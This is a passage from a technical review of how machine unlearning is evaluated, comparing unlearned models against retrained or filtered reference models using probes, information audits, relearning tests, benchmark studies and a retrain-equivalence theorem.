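| SCRUB | 0% | 0.52 | 46.0% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.09 | 74.7% |
| SSD | 0% | 0.60 | 70.2% |
| POUR-D | 0% | 0.63 | 70.2% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 0.63 | 83.4% |

(The table leaves out two methods, Boundary Shrink and UNSIR, which damaged the model's accuracy on the other nine classes.)

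The baseline is the retrained model's 45.1%. That network never trained on airplanes, but what it learned from birds, ships and trucks is enough for a new head to pick out almost half of the airplanes. So a successful probe is evidence of leftover knowledge only if it does better than it would on a model never trained on the forgotten data. Four of the five methods in the table fail by that standard.

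SCRUB gets a nearly perfect result on the probe test, yet its CKA score is lower than the original model's before any unlearning. POUR-P has one of the best CKA scores but the worst probe result. CKA, like FADE, also registers differences unrelated to the forgotten data, so the probe is better evidence of what a model has kept.

The mismatch extends to the data the models were supposed to keep. The researchers checked whether unlearning moved the average activations in the same direction as retraining, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same). For airplanes, six of the seven methods scored between 0.77 and 0.93, not far from the extra retrained model's 0.96. For the other nine classes, the extra retrained model scored 0.54, while SCRUB, SSD and Boundary Shrink scored about −0.3.

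Six of the seven methods fell outside the retrained range on all six measures. The seventh, POUR-P, fell outside it on four and was inconclusive on two. The extra retrained model was inside the range on five measures and inconclusive on one. The pattern was similar on harder data sets and other networks, but those tests used only one retrained model, so there was no range to compare with.

### An audit in bits

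Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measured how much information about the forget set the original and unlearned language models share. They trained two simple classifiers, one on each model's final-layer activations, to predict whether a text belonged to the forget set, while also pushing them to give the same answers. Any information that still let the classifiers predict this under that constraint must be present in both models. Goel and colleagues call it residual knowledge and measure it in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question with even odds.

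| Llama 8B on TOFU | Residual knowledge (bits) | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Gradient difference | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| NPO | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| SimNPO | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Never-trained | 0.002 | 1.00 |

All five methods easily pass TOFU's forget quality test, but even RMU has 40 times the residual knowledge of the never-trained model. The ranking was the same for Gemma 9B and Qwen 7B. Gradient ascent's forget quality is surprisingly high. Block and colleagues got 0.000 for it on the two larger forget sets, so the two set-ups presumably differ.

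Like the audit bounds on $\varepsilon$, these estimates are lower bounds, so a low estimate is weak evidence that the information is gone. The evidence is especially weak for RMU, which pushes activations towards a random vector. This may make the information hard for a simple classifier to read while leaving it in the weights.

Goel and colleagues also attacked the unlearned models by fine-tuning them on harmless data. Across the three model families, residual knowledge correlated with the success of these attacks at 0.60 to 0.71, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a membership inference score. The knowledge left in the activations thus seems somewhat related to what further training can recover.

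### How one training step can separate two models

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove a result that helps explain this connection. Take two models with identical outputs and train only their heads, for a single step, on example $i$. The prediction for another example $j$ then changes by

$$-\eta\,(h_i \cdot h_j)\,g_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. Both are the same in the two models. The dot product $h_i \cdot h_j$, which measures how much the activations for the two examples overlap, can differ.

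In the invented example above, suppose two sentences from the woman's article both have activations (1, 0) in the never-trained model and (1, 3) in the unlearned one. The dot product of the two sentences' activations is 1 in the first model and $1 + 9 = 10$ in the second. One step of training on the first sentence therefore changes the unlearned model's prediction for the second sentence ten times as much as it changes the never-trained model's.

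Dolgova and colleagues prove that the two models stay equal after every possible step of this kind only if all their dot products match. If they don't, the sum of the resulting squared prediction gaps over all the examples equals the sum of the squared differences between the dot products, after adjusting for the sizes of the step and the gradients.

The result covers only updates to the head, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes every layer. It also implies that fast relearning isn't always a sign of leftover knowledge. For example, doubling all of a model's activations and halving the weights of its head leaves the outputs unchanged but makes every dot product between activations four times as large. The model would learn four times as fast per step, even though it contains no more knowledge.

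### Why retraining can produce new features

Dolgova and colleagues construct a case in which subtracting whatever the original model learned from the forget set does not produce the never-trained model, even though the forget set is a tiny share of the data.

In their example, every input contains a shortcut that reveals the correct label and a subtler pattern, the product of two numbers. The sign of this product agrees with the label in the retain set and is always the opposite in the forget set. Suppose the forget set is 1% of the data. The product has size 0.01 in each retained example and 0.99 in each forgotten one, so the two groups cancel out exactly ($0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.01 \times 0.99$). A model trained on all the data gets no benefit from the pattern and learns only the shortcut. Without the forget set, the pattern reliably predicts the label, and as retraining continues, the shortcut's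 strength relative to the pattern shrinks towards zero.

To match the retrained model, an unlearned model would have to learn something the original never learned. Dolgova and colleagues prove that training on random labels for the forget set doesn't achieve this, even when combined with training on the retain set. With a 1% forget set, the shortcut ends up about 50 times as strong as the pattern. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance between the two, but it can take almost as long as retraining.

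The example is contrived, since each forgotten input carries a signal 99 times as strong as a retained input's. A single Wikipedia article is unlikely to suppress a pattern that runs through the rest of the web. But the proof shows that deleting a small amount of data does not always leave a model's features almost unchanged.

### Features under eight unlearning methods

Dolgova and colleagues then looked for the same problem in a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, with 20 of its 100 classes as the forget set. They defined a feature as a pattern of strong and weak responses across a set of images and grouped similar patterns from independently trained models. Because features vary with the random seed, they compared groups of 20 models instead of single models. Retraining removed some of the original model's features and added others to a similar extent.

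None of the eight unlearning methods produced features close to the retrained model's on the forget set, although most did well on the standard tests. Influence unlearning, which estimates how the weights would differ without the forget set, barely changed the original features. Other methods changed them a lot but brought them no closer to the retrained model's, so distance from the original model is a poor measure of success here too.

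To see whether this mattered in further training, the researchers froze each network, trained a new head on the retain set plus half of the forget set, and tested it on the whole forget set. Models with a larger feature mismatch tended to differ more in accuracy from the retrained model, except for the original model and influence unlearning, which formed a separate cluster. Some methods were more accurate than the retrained model and others were less accurate.

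A second test used photographs of 102 kinds of flower, unrelated to the deletion. With a new head, the retrained network recognized 90.3% of the photographs and the original network 89.7%. Influence unlearning also scored 89.7%, but the other seven methods scored between 75.5% and 85.6%. Their lower scores reflect damage from unlearning rather than leftover knowledge, since the original network had all of that knowledge and still scored well. Influence unlearning probably avoided the damage because it changed the network so little.

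Dolgova and colleagues also tested whether the missing features caused these gaps. Adding the missing features from retrained models to networks unlearned with SalUn recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers, while adding random features did not. When they also removed the features that the retrained models lacked, the relearning results moved closer to those of the retrained model. A control that removed the same features but added random ones also helped, but less, so both changes seem to matter.

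### Relearning speed as a measurement

Many studies find that an unlearned model regains the forgotten material after a little more training. This alone proves little, because a model never trained on the forget set would also learn the material if trained on it. A fair comparison trains both models on the same material and checks whether the unlearned one learns it faster. If it does, something in its weights helped, although the example with the doubled activations shows that this need not be a forgotten fact.

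*Erased, but Not Gone* reports such a comparison. The researchers trained models on five airplane images and counted the epochs (passes over those images) until the models recognized at least 90% of new airplanes.

| Model | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Accuracy on the other nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
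| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | Not reached | Not applicable |

SSD and POUR-D recovered sooner than any of the retrained models and forgot less about the other classes while doing so. SCRUB looks ten times as fast, but recovery speed is only informative if the model still works on the other classes. By the end, SCRUB misclassified every image from those classes, presumably because it was labeling every image an airplane.

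Amnesiac never recovered in the time allowed, even though the linear probe could identify airplanes from its activations much better than from the retrained model's. SCRUB had almost the same probe result as the retrained model. So relearning from five images can rank the same methods quite differently from the probe, which trains a new head on thousands of airplanes.

In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) found that unlearned image generators can learn the forgotten class more slowly than a model retrained without it. They removed the digit 1 from a handwritten-digit model, and male faces from a celebrity-portrait model. They then trained the unlearned and retrained models on 20 examples of the forgotten class for 50 steps, and measured how much that class's share of the generated images changed. The table gives this change relative to the retrained model's.

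| Method | Digit 1 | Male faces |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | – |
| Ascent alternating with retain training | 0.32 | – |
| Feature unlearning (Moon et al.) | 0.26 | 1.44 |
| Gradient surgery | 0.29 | 1.33 |
| UNO | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| UNO-S | 0.29 | 1.53 |

Compared with the retrained model, the digit was harder to relearn after every method, and the forgotten face class was easier to relearn after every method tested on faces. Each number comes from one run and 128 generated images, so the small differences between methods mean little. Gradient ascent's zero isn't a success, because the model no longer produced recognizable digits.

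A model equivalent to the retrained one would score about 1, not 0.27, although Mandal and Gottwald take the slow recovery of the digit as a sign that the model had really forgotten it. The low scores could be the relearning counterpart of over-unlearning, in which unlearning pushed the models away from the digit and they had to undo that push before they could learn it again.

### Relearning from harmless text

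Sometimes further training brings back the forgotten material even though the new text doesn't contain it, which is called *benign relearning*. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Hu and colleagues had a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel and then trained it on general descriptions of the characters. The model reproduced the passage.

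Yoon and colleagues found that the form of the sentences used for relearning matters more than whether they share a topic with the forgotten data. They had Llama-2-7B unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors and then tested whether it could still give their full names. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other contained questions asking for the full names of different authors, worded much like the test questions.

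After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set brought back none of the names, even though that set contains them. Training on the second set brought names back within a few steps. A model unlearned with SCRUB recovered all the names.

Yoon and colleagues trace this to the wording of TOFU's answers. Unlearning lowered the probability of the stock opening, "The full name of the author is", more than it lowered the probability of the name itself. Training on other authors restored the opening, and the forgotten name followed. When they paraphrased the questions before unlearning, so that no single wording dominated, and then unlearned for 50 steps, further training didn't restore the names. The model also kept more of its knowledge of the retained authors, with a ROUGE score of 0.41, compared with 0.10 without paraphrasing.

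The study assumes that a never-trained model wouldn't recover the names. That is safe for the second relearning set, since nobody could guess "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" from a birthplace and a date. It is less safe for another result, where training on "Lorem ipsum" filler brought back answers about Harry Potter about as well as training on text about the subject did. The study measured recovery by how much the wording overlapped with the original model's answers. Training on almost anything might help a damaged model write normal sentences again, which would raise the overlap without restoring any facts. Running a never-trained model through the same test would show how much overlap to expect from ordinary guesses.

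### Comparisons with filtered models

When the aim is to remove a whole topic from a language model, the nearest thing to a never-trained model is a filtered model, pretrained from scratch on data without that topic. Researchers have compared how much text it takes to teach the topic to filtered and unlearned models. In one such study, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Rathi and Radford (2026) report in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that this model was ten times as resistant to hostile fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training.

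Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous topic. They compared three kinds of filtering:

- **Document filtering** drops every document that a classifier labels as medical.
- **Loss masking** leaves medical words in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them.
- **Token removal** also hides those words behind a placeholder, so the model never reads them.

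Token removal was a much stronger filter than document filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Document filtering leaves medical sentences in the documents it keeps, and a model can learn from those.

They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. For each model, they used the learning rate that got there fastest, which keeps a model from looking resistant just because its steps were too small. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU, the model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many.

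The RMU model started worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but it improved almost immediately with further training. RMU also left the least residual knowledge in the audit by Goel and colleagues. The two experiments used different models and data, but together they suggest that RMU hides knowledge well without removing it. Rathi and Radford tested no other unlearning method, so their results don't show whether another would resist further training for longer. The gap between RMU and filtering grew with model size.

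### Can a model resist relearning better than a filtered one?

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make medicine even harder to learn than filtering alone does. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens, from the pretraining data. After every 50 steps of normal pretraining, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, to train the model to predict them badly.

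They compared this with document filtering alone, token removal, and RMU applied to a model trained on document-filtered data. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
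| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

DETER needed 3 times as many tokens as document filtering in the smallest model and 20 times as many in the largest. RMU added less than 50% at every size. Yet before the fine-tuning, the largest RMU model gave the correct answers to medical questions a lower probability than the DETER model did, so low probabilities on correct answers are a poor guide to how well a model will resist relearning.

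An unlearned model can therefore resist learning a topic more than a model that never trained on it. The DETER model is harder to teach medicine than the filtered model, which lacks the medical documents, because DETER's developer trained it against them. That training also means the two models don't match. The DETER model gives much lower probabilities to correct medical answers, which would help an observer tell them apart.

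With the extra resistance, the models got only slightly worse at general text prediction, but they also got worse at biology, which overlaps with medicine. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model with a single random seed, and they don't know whether the trend continues in larger models or applies to dangerous topics.

Even the most resistant model caught up after fine-tuning on only 2.09 million tokens, roughly the length of 20 novels and 0.01% of its pretraining data. On medical exam questions, its lead over the model with token removal was gone by the end of a longer round of fine-tuning.

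## How good a reference is the never-trained model itself?

A never-trained model may correctly answer many questions about the forget set, because it can learn the same information from other texts or guess the answers. How many it answers correctly depends on which texts the researchers left out and how they trained the model on the rest.

### Texts that models complete after deletion

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, deleted memorized passages from a model's training data and checked whether a retrained model could still recite them:

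1. They trained a model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
2. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and noted each case in which it continued with exactly the next 25.
3. They deleted these 50-token passages from the training data, along with any text that overlapped with them under a chosen rule.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining data and counted how many of the deleted passages it still completed.

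They did this with four sizes of GPT-2, an older language model. Under the most lenient rule, they deleted only exact copies of a passage. Under the stricter rules, they deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with a passage. The last four columns of the table show the share of deleted passages that the retrained model still completed.

| Parameters | Passages deleted | Exact copies | 20-token overlap | 10-token overlap | 5-token overlap |
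|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 76,648 | 47.9% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| 774 million | 116,270 | 40.1% | 9.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 1.6 billion | 151,598 | 40.1% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 175,813 | 40.7% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

Under the most lenient rule, the retrained models could still recite at least 40% of the passages. Even under the strictest rule, the largest model recited about 1,700 passages.

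One cause is near-duplicates. Liu and colleagues picked six of the surviving passages at random and found close variants of all six in the training data. One passage quoted the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which many websites reproduce with slightly different punctuation or a few words missing. Others came from page templates, such as a genealogy site's questions about where a family comes from and what its coat of arms looks like. A model trained on this page for hundreds of surnames can complete it for a new one.

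The other cause is that some text is easy to predict. Most of the passages that survived the 5-token rule were patterns, such as the alphabet, the ten times table or a run of dates. One listed the first US presidents with their terms of office, which the model probably learned from texts that present the same dates differently. When Liu and colleagues gave the surviving passages to models trained on other data, those models completed a larger share of the passages that survived the stricter rules, which suggests that a model can recite them without training on any particular document.

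Any competent model can recite the alphabet, so it is not a flaw if the reference model reproduces predictable text. Near-duplicates left in the training data are a problem, because the retrained model has in effect trained on the text that the researchers meant to remove. Stricter deletion rules catch more near-duplicates but also delete more unrelated text. Deleting exact copies removed 0.05% of the training data, the 10-token rule removed 1.6%, and the 5-token rule removed 31%. Losing that 31% will make the model differ from the original in many ways unrelated to the forget set.

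The 40% may be higher than it would be for ordinary prose, because Liu and colleagues tested only the openings of documents, where web pages tend to put titles and standard phrases. But the same problem could easily arise with the Wikipedia article about the woman. If other websites copied it with small edits, a model retrained without the original might still reproduce it.

A dishonest developer could also exploit an overlap rule. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on many copies of a text, each with about half of its tokens replaced by random ones. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters then reproduced the text, although no copy shared a long run of tokens with the original.

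### Correct answers from TOFU's reference model

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, found that TOFU's never-trained model still gives away some of the forgotten answers, even though no website mentions TOFU's invented authors, which should avoid the problem of near-duplicates. They used Llama 3.1 8B and the 10% forget set, and had GPT-4o judge whether each reply contained specific information from the correct answer that nobody could infer from the question. Such information appeared in 98.25% of the original model's replies and 23.75% (95 of 400) of the never-trained model's.

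Some of these leaks look like ordinary guesses. The never-trained model correctly answered "no" when asked whether anyone had adapted Adib Jarrah's books for the screen. When asked how Baku inspired Elvin Mammadov, it mentioned the city's rich history and culture, as TOFU's answer does.

Another example is harder to explain as a guess. When asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's gender, the never-trained model answered that Hsiao is a member of the LGBTQ+ community, which is the answer in TOFU even though it doesn't really fit the question. The model probably learned from the other 180 authors how such questions are answered in TOFU. Kim and colleagues likewise attribute the leaks to regularities in the training data.

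The 23.75% figure probably overstates the never-trained model's knowledge, because GPT-4o seems to have counted some guesses as leaks. It is still a better baseline than zero for an unlearned model assessed by the same judge. Yuan and colleagues found a similar rate of correct answers after NPO, which suggests that many of those answers were also guesses, although their model, forget set and judge were different.

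Kim and colleagues also asked indirect questions that leave out the author's name, such as what the father of a Taiwanese author of leadership books does for a living.

| Model | Leaks, direct questions | Leaks, indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.25% | 15.60% |
| Never-trained | 23.75% | 3.60% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 2.05% |
| NPO | 8.50% | 3.15% |
| RMU | 4.00% | 14.55% |

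RMU leaks much less than the never-trained model on direct questions but four times as much on indirect ones, almost as often as the original model. NPO nearly matches the never-trained model on indirect questions, but it damaged the model, lowering its ROUGE score on the retained authors from 0.995 to 0.49.

### How the choice of forget set changes the reference

A reference is only as good as the choice of what to delete from the training data. Benchmarks come with a forget set, but someone who wants a chatbot to stop reciting a song usually just names the song, and the developer must decide which training data to remove. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studies this step with CLEANSLATE, a benchmark of 4,616 songs from the US charts and 50 books.

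A search of a collection of training texts for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" found matches in at least 147 documents. Besides lyrics websites, the lyrics appeared in a computer program, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a restaurant review. Exact matches of 25 words covered 56% of the song. Matches of five words covered 94%, but many of those could be everyday phrases. A model retrained without the lyrics websites would still be trained on much of the song.

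Jha and colleagues then tested how the choice of forget set affects unlearning. For each model, they chose 50 works that it could partly recite. They built one forget set with a keyword search of a training corpus, and another from the test passages. Besides SimNPO and RMU, they used UNDIAL, which trains a model to match an adjusted version of its own predictions. The table shows the drop in the number of passages a model could recite, averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

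| Forget set | Method | Requested works | Other works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% |
| Keyword search | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% |
| Test passages | SimNPO | 100% | 84.9% |
| Test passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% |
| Test passages | UNDIAL | 100% | 84.1% |

SimNPO's effect ranged from almost none to complete suppression, depending on the forget set. The forget sets also differed in size, which affects how long the unlearning runs. Whenever a method strongly suppressed the requested works, it also made the model forget most of the other works.

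Jha and colleagues compare these models only with their originals, so we can't tell how much a model should forget when each forget set is removed. A model retrained without the documents from the keyword search might still recite most of the requested songs, because other copies remain in the training data. SimNPO's forgetting rate of 10.5% could then be closer to the never-trained model's than UNDIAL's 98.2%. But retraining is very unlikely to make a model forget over 80% of passages from works nobody asked to remove.

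*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) warns that benchmarks often choose forget and retain sets with little in common, which makes unlearning look easier than it is. The two can overlap, as in a question about Botox as a migraine treatment, which concerns both ordinary medicine and a toxin that could be used as a weapon. A never-trained model is especially useful when they overlap, because it shows how much a model can answer from the retained material alone.

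### Requests that don't match what the model knows

The woman in the Wikipedia article can't see what the model has learned about her, so her request might leave out facts it has learned or include facts it hasn't. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested both cases with 20 of TOFU's authors. The model had learned ten answers for each author, and the request to forget covered five of them. In a second run, the request also included five answers that the model had never learned. The table gives the average probability of the answers before and after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

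| Answers | Before | Request for known answers only | Request with unknown answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but not requested | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

After the first request, the answers it left out became only slightly less probable than answers about other authors. So the drop in their probability mostly reflects general damage to the model, and forgetting some facts about an author did little to remove the rest.

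A model retrained without the five requested answers would still have trained on the other five and should give them a probability near 0.99. If the woman lists her address but leaves out her employer, a model correctly retrained without the data she listed can still name the employer.

Adding the unknown answers hardly affected the requested ones but did a lot more damage to everything else. It wouldn't change the never-trained model at all. If $D$ is the training data, $S$ the requested part of it and $N$ a set of texts that were never in it, then

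$$D \setminus (S \cup N) = D \setminus S.$$

The extra damage is therefore a departure from the reference. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that a mismatch between the request and the model's knowledge distorts measurements of unlearning, and recommends first checking that the model knew the material.

Kim, Lee and colleagues propose prompting the model for information about a person, converting its replies into questions and answers, and discarding any that it doesn't produce consistently. This helps a developer who has no access to the training data. But it doesn't identify the documents the model learned the information from, so the developer still can't tell which ones to leave out when training a matching reference.

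### Ways of building a reference

Most never-trained language models in unlearning research, including those in TOFU and MUSE, are fine-tuned from a base model that presumably doesn't know the forget set. Others are pretrained on filtered data. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained matching models with and without a set of added texts. Each approach depends on an assumption that may not hold.

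| Approach | Assumption | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on invented facts, without the forget set | The model can't guess the facts | It learns the style of the answers from the retain set |
| Fine-tuning on texts newer than the base model, without the forget set | The base model has seen nothing like them | New texts repeat old ones |
| Testing the same model on held-out texts instead of training a reference | The held-out texts are comparable with the forget set | One set is easier to predict, or training on similar texts affects both |
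| Pretraining on filtered data | The filter removes the whole topic and nothing else | Relevant sentences remain, or useful material disappears |
| Pretraining with and without added texts | The added texts are the only important difference | Similar texts remain in the rest of the data, or the two runs differ by chance |

Text can overlap with a collection that predates it. The Weeknd's song "Red Terror" is newer than one of the collections that Jha and colleagues searched, but seven-word matches in that collection covered about 20% of the song because it quotes a poem from 1910. News articles also often contain quotations and background from earlier reports. This may be one reason, besides guessing, why MUSE's never-trained model could answer some questions about articles it had never seen.

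The dates also need to be exact. Morgan Wallen released "Smile" on 31 December 2024, and a copy of the web from January 2025 already contained all its lyrics. A base model may therefore have seen a text published only weeks before its training data ends.

Benchmarks that remove knowledge acquired during pretraining usually have no never-trained model to use as a reference. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses one for TOFU, but reports only accuracy for the hazardous knowledge in WMDP. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) compares the unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP with the original model's. It also uses RWKU, a benchmark about 200 famous people. RWKU has no retain set, so the researchers made one from Wikipedia passages about 50 people the model was not meant to forget.

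### Matched pairs of pretrained models

The Hubble models come closest to a never-trained reference for facts learned in pretraining. Wei, Godbole and colleagues removed 7,540 documents from web text because they matched material the team planned to add later. They trained a *standard* model on the remaining text and a *perturbed* model on the same text in nearly the same order, with extra passages inserted between the documents. The passages included book excerpts, made-up biographies, chat logs and questions from standard tests. The models in each pair have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens.

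In an unlearning experiment, the perturbed model can serve as the original and the standard model as the never-trained reference. The added passages make up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus, so the two models are otherwise very similar. Wei, Godbole and colleagues randomly chose whether each passage would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so researchers can check whether a method works as well on a biography that appeared 256 times as on one that appeared once.

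The standard model lacks all the added passages, whereas a developer might want to remove only the biographies. This difference probably matters little, because Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained three more models, each with a single kind of added material, and these memorized that material about as well as the model trained on all the kinds together. A bigger concern is that the search for matching documents may have missed near-duplicates, especially of passages from famous books. This should be less of a problem for the made-up biographies.

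The passages that appeared zero times are a check on the assumption behind held-out texts, which is that training on similar material doesn't change a model's results on them. The perturbed model, which was trained on some of each test's questions, did no better than the standard model on the remaining questions for most tests. But it did slightly better on PopQA and worse on WinoGrande. Held-out texts can therefore be a reasonable substitute for a never-trained model, but training on similar material sometimes affects the results.

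Hubble also points to a limitation of fine-tuned references. The finished model hadn't memorized added passages that appeared only in the first quarter of pretraining, but it memorized those that appeared only in the last quarter more than those spread throughout. If the woman's article came up only early in training, the original model may already behave much like one that never saw it. In benchmarks such as TOFU, the model learns the forget set at the very end, when memorization is strongest, so the results may not apply to facts learned earlier.

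### Why one retrained model isn't enough

Even a carefully built reference is only one of the models that retraining could produce. In the invented example where never-trained models got between 1 and 7 of the 20 questions right, an unlearned model's score of 4 would seem too high compared with a reference that got 1, and too low compared with one that got 7. If the standard deviation between retraining runs is 1.5 questions, averaging the scores of nine runs reduces the standard error to 0.5 questions.

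The original model is a sample too. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, point out that researchers often run an unlearning method several times but always start from the same original model. Suppose they train $I$ original models and run the method $J$ times on each. The variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right),$$

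where $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance due to the original training and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ the variance due to the unlearning. More unlearning runs shrink only the second term. If the researchers then compare this average with that of $K$ independently retrained models, the variance of the difference has a further term, $\sigma^2_{\text{retrain}}/K$.

Lanyon and colleagues estimated the first two variances by running unlearning ten times on each of 75 original image classifiers. For UNSIR, a method that uses artificial noise, accuracy on the forgotten class had a training variance of 38.6 and an unlearning variance of 22.9, in squared percentage points. The average of ten unlearning runs from one original model would have a standard deviation of 6.4 points, compared with 2.5 points for one run from each of ten original models. More runs from a single original could not bring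 the standard deviation below 6.2 points.

The problem is worst for deterministic methods, because repeating them on the same original model always gives the same result. For a corrected version of one such method, SSD, accuracy on the forgotten class didn't vary between repeated runs but had a standard deviation of about 21 points across original models. Lanyon and colleagues hadn't retuned its settings after the correction. Other methods varied very little.

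The retrained image classifiers usually varied less than the unlearned ones, so a single reference may be adequate for their average accuracy. Relying on one is riskier for individual answers from a language model, whose probabilities varied widely between seeds in the experiment by Cho and colleagues.

Training several references is practical for small fine-tuned models. Lanyon and colleagues needed only about ten minutes to fine-tune a model with 1 billion parameters on TOFU. Pretraining takes far more compute, and Hubble has just one standard and one perturbed model for each combination of model and corpus size. Its many randomly assigned passages help average out the quirks of individual texts, but not chance differences that affect a whole training run.

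## Can unlearning produce a match with the never-trained model?

Many of the cheapest unlearning methods can't reliably match the never-trained model, according to Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. They define *retrain equivalence* through the distance between two models' predictions. For an unlearned model $\theta_u$, a never-trained model $\theta_r$ and $m$ test inputs $x_i$, the distance is

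$$d(\theta_u, \theta_r) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left\|\text{Pred}(\theta_u, x_i) - \text{Pred}(\theta_r, x_i)\right\|^2.$$

The two models are equivalent if $d$ is no larger than a tolerance $\tau$ chosen in advance.

The argument concerns *local unlearning*, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set. Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO are all local, unless the developer combines them with training on the retain set. The compute they need depends on the size of the forget set, which may be a single article, and not on the trillions of tokens in the rest of the training data.

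Matching the never-trained model is difficult because developers train language models in stages, such as pretraining, instruction tuning and safety training, and their order affects the final weights. A local unlearning method uses only the current weights and the forget set, so it can't adjust for that order.

### The theorem with one weight

Yu and colleagues study linear regression models trained in two stages, one on data set A and one on data set B. Each stage fits its own data and penalizes moving far from the previous stage's weights. One model trains on A first, and the other trains on B first. Both then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent.

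In an invented example, a model has a single weight, which starts at 0 and is also its prediction. A contains one example with the answer 4, and B contains one with the answer 8. If the penalty is as strong as the loss on the data, each stage of training moves the weight halfway to that stage's answer. Training on A and then B moves the weight from 0 to 2 and then to 5, while training on B and then A moves it from 0 to 4, where it stays. If B is the forget set, the never-trained model has a weight of 2 for either order.

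Gradient ascent pushes the weight away from 8. With a step size of 0.05, every step increases the distance from 8 by 10%.

| Steps of gradient ascent | Trained on A, then B | Trained on B, then A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.61 | 2.14 | 1.46 |
| 7 | 2.15 | 0.21 | 1.95 |
| 20 | −12.18 | −18.91 | 6.73 |

The model that trained on B last comes closest to 2 after seven steps, while the other comes closest after four, so no single number of steps is best for both.

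With more weights, the difference between the two models after $t$ steps is

$$\Delta_t = (I + M)^t \Delta_0, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{k} X_U^\top X_U,$$

where $X_U$ contains the $k$ forget-set inputs and $\eta$ is the step size. The difference grows exponentially in the directions that these inputs span and stays the same in all others. If both models were within $\tau$ of the never-trained model, they would be within $4\tau$ of each other, so at least one must fail once they are further apart than that. In the example, a tolerance of 0.25 requires each weight to be within 0.5 of the target. The two weights start exactly 1 apart, and the first step already separates them too much.

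### How strong is the theorem?

The exponential growth is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because developers stop gradient ascent long before it moves far from the target. Ascent would eventually move that far even with only one possible training order, as both columns of the table show. Someone who knew the training order and the target could choose four steps or seven, but a real developer wouldn't know the target.

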